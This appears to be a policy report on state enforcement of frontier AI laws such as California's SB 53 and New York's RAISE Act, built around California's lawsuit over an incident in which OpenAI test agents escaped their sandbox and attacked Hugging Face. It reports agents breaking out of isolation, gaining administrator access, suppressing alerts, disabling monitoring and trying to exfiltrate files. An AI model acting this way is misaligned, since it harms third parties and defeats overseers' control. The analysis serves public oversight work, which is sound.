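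OpenAI would have another argument, though. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold and was treating it as High anyway. If a state penalized a developer for failing to meet duties that applied only because of a cautious classification, other developers might become slower to classify a model as dangerous. An attorney general could reasonably consider that when deciding whether to sue or how large a penalty to seek.

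If OpenAI is right about the wording, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and a lawyer would need expert help to judge that. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project argued that these couldn't prove the ability was absent, especially since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI's own card also contains some evidence for that side, since it describes the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy." But doing better than earlier models is far short of carrying out a major cyberattack alone, and the published evidence doesn't settle whether the model could do that.

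The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is." The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models in internal testing attacked another company's computers. Fortune (2026) reported that Calvin and Johnston both thought a model used inside OpenAI had met the framework's "Critical" cyber level. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards, so a model's classification matters much more.

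### Redacted and classified information

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Developers decide which redactions are necessary. An attorney general who disagreed could claim that the document didn't comply, but might need a subpoena to find out what the developer had removed.

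Some redactions are clearly justified, such as those that hide the exact prompts that got past a developer's biological safeguards. But a reviewer can't tell whether a redaction hides a dangerous prompt or an embarrassing score without seeing the original or trusting someone who has.

Developers can also leave out information without redacting anything, because the statutes require only summaries of risk assessments. The cyber safeguards section of OpenAI's card, for example, is a public summary of an internal report that also contained details useful to attackers. OpenAI's safety advisers relied on the internal report when they found the safeguards sufficient, so outsiders can't check that finding against the main document behind it. SB 53 requires developers to keep the information they redact from published documents for five years, but this duty might not cover a report they never published.

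Outside evaluators also face limits. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, which it understood to be about confidential information. But it notes that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. When a transparency report describes the role of outside evaluators, a reviewer should ask what they could publish and whether they saw the final model.

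An investigation may not produce the evidence a reviewer needs. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If so, the state sued without much of the evidence a technical reviewer would want.

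Classified information is a harder barrier. For nuclear and radiological risks, OpenAI's framework calls for heightened safeguards in consultation with the US government, taking account of classification rules. The questions in a good test of nuclear weapons knowledge may be classified. Federal agencies decide who can see such material, and a state subpoena doesn't override their decisions. Some state emergency officials hold federal security clearances, but an attorney general's consumer lawyers usually don't. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a developer might be unable to tell the state about tests it ran under such a contract.

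A state reviewer without a clearance could still ask the developer which agency it consulted and when, which version of the model the agency tested, and whether the agency recommended changes before release. The answers would help show whether the developer followed its framework. But the state would have to rely on the federal agency to judge whether the nuclear safeguards were adequate.

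## What happens when a state uses consumer law against a frontier developer?

An attorney general has fewer technical questions to answer once a model has caused visible trouble. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its AI agents had carried out in July during internal testing. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the BBC described the suit as apparently the first by a US state over the attack. Bonta sued under general state law rather than SB 53, so the case tests how far ordinary consumer powers reach over a frontier developer when the trouble came from an experiment instead of a product.

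### From the attack to the lawsuit

OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, the Associated Press reports. It has since called the attack a "warning shot," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

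California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. Bonta's office says OpenAI never answered its "detailed questions" about those incidents. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office multiple times.

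Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief officials without giving them the records they need to check the briefing. For each incident, an investigator would want a few facts that only OpenAI could provide: which model was running, what OpenAI had told it to do, what it reached, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

The state sued less than seven weeks after it served the subpoena. A separate court fight over the subpoena might have been as lengthy as the Texas attorney general's 20-month dispute with PFLAG. A lawsuit gives the state discovery, in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other under a judge's supervision. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened.

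The drawback is that California had to file before it had much evidence. It makes its allegations "based on information and belief," which means the state believes them but doesn't know them first-hand. The office is also still looking for witnesses and, according to the Los Angeles Times, has encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact it.

### What California alleges

The first claim falls under the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and promised robust monitoring and sandboxes, which are isolated testing environments that a model should not be able to leave. The state calls these statements misleading and alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored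 or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.

As in a consumer case against the seller of an ordinary product, the state would need to show what OpenAI told the public, what it did, and that the difference was likely to deceive people. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and then learned of a two-day attack from the victim, a judge wouldn't need to understand how the models work to see the problem. But OpenAI could reasonably argue that nobody takes "oversight" to mean catching every escape, or that hardly any customer chose ChatGPT because of how the company tests unreleased models. The exact wording of its promises will matter a lot.

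The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. States traditionally use nuisance law against hazards such as polluted water. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing enabled break-ins and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing this way. The remedy for a nuisance is abatement, an order to end the hazard, so this claim suits a state that mainly wants OpenAI to change how it works.

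Nuisance is also the harder claim to prove. Testing for dangerous capabilities has obvious social value because it lets developers find out what a model can do before the public gets it. The state therefore has to show that OpenAI ran these tests badly. That requires evidence of what a competent developer would have done, and comparing a promise with what happened would not be enough.

California alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the protections in its public models while experimenting. Testing what a model can do often requires this, because testers learn little about how the model could help someone who got past its refusals if it refuses every dangerous request. A lawyer could easily see the practice itself as reckless, but the better question is whether the isolation was strong enough for a model without those protections, which a security specialist would have to answer.

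Bonta compared AI with more familiar products at his press conference, saying, "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). But cars and toys have detailed safety standards, and a court can ask whether a manufacturer met them. No state has set a standard for how securely a developer must confine an agent during a test.

### What are the 80 incidents?

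California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents," and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his office calling it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents."

These phrases do not mean the same thing. Losing control of an agent could mean that it attacked a hospital, or that it opened an off-limits website and someone stopped it a minute later. IBTimes UK rightly points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state has described a few of the more serious incidents, alleging that agents accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June and that others got administrator-level access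 to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to Myrow, OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. Without a list of the incidents, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 80 were trivial.

Still, the consumer investigation probably obtained a number that SB 53's reporting channel would have missed. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from these tests, and unless someone is killed or injured, a developer has to report only certain kinds of deception by a model. Most of the 80 incidents could easily fall outside that category, but an attorney general with a subpoena can ask about all of them.

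OpenAI's main reply is that the suit seems to target one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also told reporters that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) has the fullest version of this statement.

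The claim about other labs is plausible. The AI company Cohere said a model made by Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. If every lab has the problem, the state will have a harder time arguing that OpenAI was unusually careless. This would not excuse OpenAI from the deception claim, because a company that promises constant oversight has to provide it even if its competitors don't.

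### Why didn't California use SB 53?

California did not bring a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the state seeks the Unfair Competition Law's $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million. SB 53 could still support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because breaking another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under that statute. But neither the complaint's introduction nor the accounts by the Associated Press, Smalley and IBTimes UK mention this argument, and none explains why the state left SB 53 out.

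Bonta's office doesn't seem to have treated the matter as an SB 53 investigation at first either. In September he said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article. That list omits SB 53, but this is weak evidence because the list is second-hand and may be incomplete.

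Bonta is probably using the consumer law partly because he wants a court order, and SB 53's penalty section provides only for money. SB 53 also fits the facts awkwardly because its ban on false statements applies to those about catastrophic risk and compliance with a developer's own framework. OpenAI could argue that a general promise about sandboxes concerns neither. It could also raise SB 53's good-faith defense, which isn't available under the consumer law.

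California's best SB 53 claim might have been that OpenAI didn't follow its own frontier framework, a claim the good-faith defense does not cover. The state does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." Critics who disputed OpenAI's compliance in February thought a model used inside the company had reached the framework's "Critical" cyber level. To argue this, the state would have had to prove what the model could do, and OpenAI had most of the evidence. The state may bring such a claim after discovery. It would need the version of the framework in force in July, because OpenAI rewrote the framework after the breach, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

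The consumer law's penalties could be much smaller or much larger than SB 53's, depending on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000, which is less than one maximum penalty under SB 53. If it counted one violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading promise, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state hasn't yet had to say how it would count.

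### Who found the technical facts?

Most of the state's technical allegations trace back to OpenAI. The table shows where the main ones appear to come from.

| Allegation | Apparent source |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days | Published reports on the incident |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office |
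| Agents accessed code databases, websites and foreign government health data | OpenAI and unnamed third parties |
| Agents got administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems | OpenAI or unnamed third parties |
| Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | An OpenAI report from early October |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | An OpenAI research report published a month later |
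| OpenAI missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack | Not stated in the complaint's introduction |

Outside investigators had also examined the Hugging Face attack before California sued. Fortune reported in August that OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had published reports on it. METR put the number of agents in the attack at about 700, the same figure IBTimes UK gives in its account of the lawsuit. So the state could describe the attack in some detail without examining any computer logs itself.

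None of these allegations appears to come from tests or analysis by the state's own experts. The office may still have had technical help, since Bonta had announced plans a year earlier to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists, and a complaint's caption names only lawyers. This one lists eight besides Bonta, compared with the two Massachusetts credited in the Earnest case. But good lawyers could have drafted the allegations from published reports and OpenAI's answers.

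This may be enough for the deception claim, because a company's own statements are good evidence against it in court and OpenAI will struggle to deny its own reports. The state will need more for the nuisance claim. Since a METR report isn't a witness, the state would need an expert to explain the findings, describe what adequate confinement would have looked like in July 2026, and say whether it would have stopped the agents. The state also needs basic facts from discovery, such as which models took part. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI has said only that they included GPT-5.6 and an "even more capable pre-release model."

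When a state builds a case from a company's disclosures, other companies may disclose less. OpenAI gave Attorney General Bonta a figure, and he put it in a press statement. Another developer with a similar list of incidents may now share as little as the law allows. A suit that punishes misleading promises should make developers more careful about what they promise, but it could also lead them to promise and disclose less. SB 53 only partly solves this because its reporting duty is narrow.

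### What are other states doing?

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI and Altman marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, the lawsuit grew out of a criminal investigation that Florida opened in April in connection with a shooting at Florida State University.

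Barmann calls the Florida suit similar to California's. Both allege that OpenAI knew about dangers and hid them, but the evidence is quite different. Florida can look for users, parents, advertisements and chat logs. California's case involves harm to companies and governments that may not have bought anything from OpenAI. Proving what ChatGPT told a teenager doesn't teach an office how to prove what an agent did inside a research environment. Both offices would still ask who warned the company's managers and what the managers did next, which consumer lawyers are used to proving from emails.

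After the Hugging Face attack, Florida also joined a group of Republican attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa. The group wrote to Altman on August 3. Park's *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* reports that the group told OpenAI to preserve its evidence. Reports usually give the group's size as 15, though Park names 15 states besides Iowa, including Texas and Utah. None of the states in the group has a frontier AI law.

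The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further than the multistate letter by announcing a subpoena on August 24, five weeks before California served its own. The Next Web found that 6 of the 16 requests in Alabama's subpoena copied the letter almost word for word. Reusing another state's questions is an easy way for offices with small staffs to share work.

Alabama issued the subpoena under its ordinary deceptive trade practices law (section 8-19-9 of the state code). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly as the events described in OpenAI's blog post and anything related to them. This is a sensible way to start when the company knows far more than the state, but the definition may not cover an unrelated incident that OpenAI hasn't described.

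Alabama also asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. An investigator can ask for this without knowing anything about AI, and could use the answers to find people who understand the technical records. But employees may become less willing to put concerns in writing if they expect a state to collect their names.

Some attorneys general have described the incident loosely. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* refers to a model that OpenAI "released" in July, which suggests a product on the market, but the models were in internal testing. The difference would matter in court because many consumer claims depend on something a company sold or advertised, and an office that misunderstood the facts might plead them incorrectly.

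Far more states joined an investigation of OpenAI's ordinary products. In June, 42 states subpoenaed the company's records on advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, and the treatment of minors and older people, according to eWeek. They also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The comparison with the smaller group behind the Hugging Face letter is imperfect, since that effort was partisan and some states may have been waiting for California. But it suggests that attorneys general find it easier to cooperate when their own residents use the product.

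### What could a judge order?

California wants a court to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget. It also wants civil penalties, the return of money OpenAI got through unfair competition, and disgorgement, meaning OpenAI would give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court had ruled on any of this when IBTimes UK described the case in mid-November 2026.

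The amount OpenAI would have to return would be hard to calculate. Hugging Face presumably spent a lot cleaning up after the attack, but OpenAI didn't receive that money and so can't return it. Unreleased models in a test don't earn revenue. The state could try to show that OpenAI won customers by exaggerating how safely it develops its models, or that careless testing let it release products sooner. An economist would have to estimate how much OpenAI gained from either.

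The court order would matter more, and a judge could supervise some versions of it more easily than others. If the order required OpenAI to report every loss of control to the state within a week, the judge could tell whether a report had arrived, although the parties would have to agree on what counts as a loss of control. If it required OpenAI to keep its testing environments "secure," the company and the state would disagree about whether it had complied, and the judge would have to choose between their experts every time OpenAI changed its systems. The order could also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's research found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, so monitoring that works for this year's agents might fail with next year's.

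A more workable order would appoint an independent specialist to inspect OpenAI's testing and report to the court. The specialist, rather than the state, would then make most of the technical judgments. The court could not easily resolve the secrecy problem, because the specialist would see unreleased models and security weaknesses that OpenAI has good reasons to hide, and the public might learn little from the reports.

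A settlement might be the quickest way to get detailed safeguards, because OpenAI's engineers could help write terms that a judge would hesitate to impose. Consumer offices routinely negotiate such agreements. But Myrow points out that the public would probably see much less of the evidence if the case settled before trial. The state would also give up the chance of a ruling that other developers would have to take seriously.

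California also has a financial interest in the outcome. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued despite this interest, but it may matter more when his office decides whether to insist on safeguards that would slow the companies down.

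The federal government could also act. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. According to Barmann, OpenAI and Anthropic support a broad AI bill in Congress, which had not passed when California sued.

All of this depends on an incident that had a victim. Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI, which announced it a few days later, so Bonta's office did not have to discover it. If OpenAI had skipped a biological-weapons test instead, no other company would have detected a break-in, and the subpoenas might never have gone out.

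### What did California get from OpenAI in 2025?

Bonta obtained safety commitments from OpenAI a year before the lawsuit, without alleging that the company had broken any law. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, needed approval to restructure in 2025, and Bonta was one of the officials who approved the plan. In return, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks.

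Attorney General Bonta's power came from charity law. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains that California treats nonprofits as charities and that the attorney general supervises their assets. The foundation belonged to a coalition that wanted Bonta to make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars in charitable assets to independent nonprofits. Bonta had something OpenAI wanted, much as Utah's AI office did with Doctronic, so he could ask for safeguards that no statute required.

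The agreement gave California a commitment covering every model instead of a response to one accident. It did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, though it's unclear whether the committee was supposed to review models before internal testing or only before release. The lawsuit's caption doesn't list a claim for breach of the agreement. Still, the state has good reason to ask in discovery what the committee knew about the July tests and whether anyone told it about earlier escapes.

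Other states can't easily copy this. Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have never been charities, so they don't need an attorney general's permission to reorganize in the way OpenAI did. OpenAI already has the approval it needed. California can enforce the promises it got in 2025, but if it wants stronger ones, it will have to win them in court, negotiate them in a settlement or persuade the legislature to require them.

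## Have states given frontier oversight to their consumer AI enforcers?

California, New York and Illinois have given their consumer enforcers only part of the job. In all three states the attorney general brings the main lawsuits, but another agency receives most of the filings that could reveal a violation, so the enforcers depend on other agencies for some of what they need to know. In California, SB 53 sends reports of AI safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. Attorney General Rob Bonta seems to have learned from OpenAI itself, after asking, how often the company lost control of its agents.

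### California's four agencies

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. It may pass incident reports to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it can't penalize a developer. The Department of Technology reviews the act's definitions every year and recommends changes. The attorney general receives reports from developers' employees and sues for penalties.

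An earlier text of SB 53 sent incident reports to the attorney general instead of the Office of Emergency Services. The reason for the change is unclear, but the office is arguably a better recipient because a report may be the first warning of an emergency. The office runs a 24-hour warning center and houses the state's cybersecurity center, and its staff would check whether the danger was over before considering who was liable. Developers might also report more candidly to an agency that can't sue them, though this effect is probably small because the office can forward their reports to one that can.

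The drawback is that SB 53 doesn't require the office to tell the attorney general anything. Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident on March 1 and reports it on April 10. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, so the report is evidence of a violation. But an emergency official trying to find out whether the model is still outside the developer's control may not check the dates, and the attorney general may never see the report.

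In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom gave a role to a fourth body, the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's internal administration. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated their developers' security. It directs the agency to speed up implementation of two laws Newsom signed that month. SB 813 sets up independent audits of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The agency must publish its criteria for the independent organizations by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the registry by December 1, 2027, Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports.

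Together with the Office of Emergency Services, the agency also had to recommend changes to the law by November 16, 2026, which happened to be the day Bonta sued OpenAI. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists the four ideas under consideration:

- an independent organization working on-site at each frontier developer
- outside verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file
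- an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch," for frontier models
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include losses of control like the Hugging Face attack

LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Neither Asianet Newsable nor Random Lengths News mentions any role for the attorney general, whose office began investigating the same attack that month.

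The wider definition would matter most to Bonta's office, because developers would probably have to report many more incidents like OpenAI's 80. But the reports would still go to the Office of Emergency Services, so Bonta's office would need a standing arrangement to see them.

### Illinois and New York's first draft

Illinois avoids this problem. Its emergency agency receives all the filings, but developers must also send incident and audit reports to the attorney general, who would therefore have the late report on the day it was filed. The attorney general's office would still need someone to read the report, and the office won't receive the summaries of internal-use risk unless the agency shares them.

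New York nearly had a similar arrangement. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have required developers to report safety incidents to both the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to JD Supra. Developers would also have had to send both agencies documentation of their safety protocols, according to Alston & Bird. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*, the attorney general's office helped draft the act.

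The original act also covered more incidents. JD Supra's summary includes control failures and autonomous behavior by a model that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The March 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a reportable incident and sent the reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. As a result, the attorney general would not automatically receive copies of the reports, and developers would not have to report many of the incidents the original act covered.

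Hochul had complained that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That explains why she wanted a rewrite, but not why the reports went to a different agency. She may have wanted a regulator that already had technical staff, as the Department of Financial Services did.

### What DIGIT can do

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Hochul proposed it in January 2026 as a central body for digital safety, covering areas such as social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots, according to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). Frontier AI is only part of that plan.

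Under the amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, DIGIT must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. It receives the summaries of internal-use risk and must limit access to them. It also registers large frontier developers and publishes a list of them. Starting in 2028, it must publish a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law.

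DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A developer must name its major owners and three people who will answer the state's questions. This basic information would save an investigator some time, because finding the right person to question at a large company can take weeks.

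The summaries of internal-use risk are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The first full quarter under the law ends on March 31, 2027, so DIGIT should receive summaries from every large developer by the end of April, unless it has agreed to a different schedule with some of them. Because the summaries will arrive at about the same time, they will be easier to compare, but DIGIT will need several capable reviewers for a few weeks every quarter and much less of their time in between.

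DIGIT's most useful power may be to write rules. The act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. The act requires developers only to publish their frameworks, but DIGIT could also require them to send the frameworks to the state. It could arguably also make each developer state every quarter how many possible incidents it looked into and, if it reported none, explain why. New York City's bias audit law never required a similar explanation from employers.

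On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, the deputy director in charge of the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

Gilman's background suits much of the work. Compliance officers check whether a company kept the promises in its own policies, which is also the main question under a frontier framework. Having done this from the inside, he should be good at spotting promises too vague to test. That job is less likely to have taught him how to judge whether testers tried hard enough to make a model help with a weapon, so DIGIT will need other people for that.

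DIGIT's staff size is unclear. WRFA, a local radio station, reported in September that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months, but did not give a number. Department of Financial Services staff who know cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation were already working on the law. A university center will also help DIGIT review frameworks.

### Which cases can each New York body bring?

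Both DIGIT and the attorney general can penalize a large frontier developer, but for different things. The table is based on the amended act, except for the last row.

| Violation | Who acts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to file a registration statement, or to correct a false one | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Failing to pay a share of the oversight costs | DIGIT, after notice and a hearing | The amount owed |
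| Missing or noncompliant framework, transparency report or risk summary | Attorney general, in court | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| False or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the developer's framework | Attorney general, in court | Same |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | Attorney general, in court | Same |
| Failing to follow its own framework | Attorney general, in court | Same |
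| Deceiving consumers or protecting their data badly | Attorney general, under other laws | Depends on the law |

DIGIT can therefore penalize a developer that fails to register but not one that files a misleading risk summary. It could fine a developer $365,000 for going a full year without registering. The attorney general might be able to seek another $1 million by arguing that the registration statement is also a required document. A state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

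The act also leaves a gap for smaller companies. If a startup with $100 million in revenue trained a frontier model and hid an incident it had to report, neither body could collect a penalty under the act.

The attorney general can also use older laws to seek remedies beyond the act's monetary penalties. When a business repeatedly breaks the law, New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to order it to stop and to pay restitution. If a developer repeatedly ignored its own framework, the attorney general could argue that it had repeatedly broken the law and ask a court to order it to follow the framework. No court has considered this argument, and a developer would probably reply that the legislature chose monetary penalties instead of court orders.

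DIGIT and the attorney general depend on each other in most serious cases. DIGIT may have a summary that contradicts what a developer told the public, but only the attorney general can sue over it. The act requires DIGIT only to "consider" sending incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, so a reviewer has to recognize that a strange summary might be evidence of a violation and decide to send it. Anything DIGIT sends stays exempt from the state's public records law, so secrecy is not a good reason to hold it back.

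DIGIT also has no express power under the act to subpoena a developer's test records. The Department of Financial Services can compel evidence from the companies it licenses, but it's unclear whether its general investigative powers extend to a frontier developer under this act. DIGIT could ask questions and write rules, but if a developer gave evasive answers, the attorney general would be better placed to compel fuller ones.

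### Has the Department of Financial Services done this before?

Frontier AI is outside the department's usual work of regulating banks and insurers, but the department has twice had to learn about a new technology quickly. In 2015 it began licensing companies that do virtual currency business with New Yorkers. In 2017 it adopted a cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other licensed companies. They must run a security program, certify their compliance every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act.

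The department built a staff for this work and set up a separate cybersecurity division in 2019. It also learned to bring difficult cases. In January 2023, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance after the department found that it had let more than 100,000 alerts about suspicious transactions pile up. Reviewing those alerts was harder than comparing an advertisement with a product, because it required people who understood how Coinbase monitored its customers.

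This is good evidence that the department can build technical expertise, but doing so took years. The department brought its first charges under the cybersecurity rule, against the title insurer First American, in July 2020, more than three years after the rule took effect. The case settled in November 2023 for $1 million. If DIGIT followed the same schedule, New York's first serious RAISE Act case might come in 2030, when the models involved would be long out of date.

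Some of a cybersecurity examiner's expertise should transfer. A framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft, and an examiner could judge that section well. An examiner could also understand how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. But knowing how a bank should protect customer accounts doesn't help an examiner judge a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

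The department's powers over frontier developers are also much weaker than its powers over banks and exchanges. A virtual currency company needs a license, and the department examines its books and systems and can suspend or revoke the license if it doesn't cooperate, so Coinbase had strong reasons to settle. A large frontier developer must register before operating in New York, but the act doesn't provide for regular inspections or let DIGIT refuse a complete registration on the grounds that a model is unsafe. The department learned much of what it knows about cybersecurity by examining companies, while DIGIT will mostly read what companies send it.

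A proposed second RAISE Act would give regulators some of this back. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the proposal would let them scrutinize how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and potentially limit the computing resources AI companies use. That would be closer to how the department supervises banks, but it would also need many more people than DIGIT seems to have.

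### The attorney general's ASSET Unit

On November 17, 2026, a week after the portal opened, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead the office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

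Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says that the ASSET Unit sits within that division and will work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology. New York has therefore placed frontier enforcement among its economic and consumer lawyers, the clearest case so far of a state adding frontier oversight to an existing consumer enforcement operation.

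The RAISE Act is only one of the laws on the unit's list, and the only one about catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring also lists:

- a law requiring chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and tell users they aren't talking to a human
- a ban on unsafe chatbot features for children, which starts in June 2027
- the SHIELD Act, which requires companies to protect personal data
- a criminal law against distributing intimate images, including AI-generated ones
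- a law requiring advertisements to disclose AI-generated performers

The unit will also work on digital scams, privacy and online safety, develop policy proposals, and lend technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office.

Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) suggests this is the first state enforcement team to focus solely on AI. That is probably right, though the SHIELD Act and the law on intimate images also apply to much conduct that doesn't involve AI. Legal 500 also reports that the office is hiring attorneys for the unit, but doesn't mention openings for engineers or scientists. The office may plan to hire some later or borrow them from the Bureau of Internet and Technology, but a unit made up only of lawyers would struggle to provide technical expertise.

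### Where would a worker report a skipped test?

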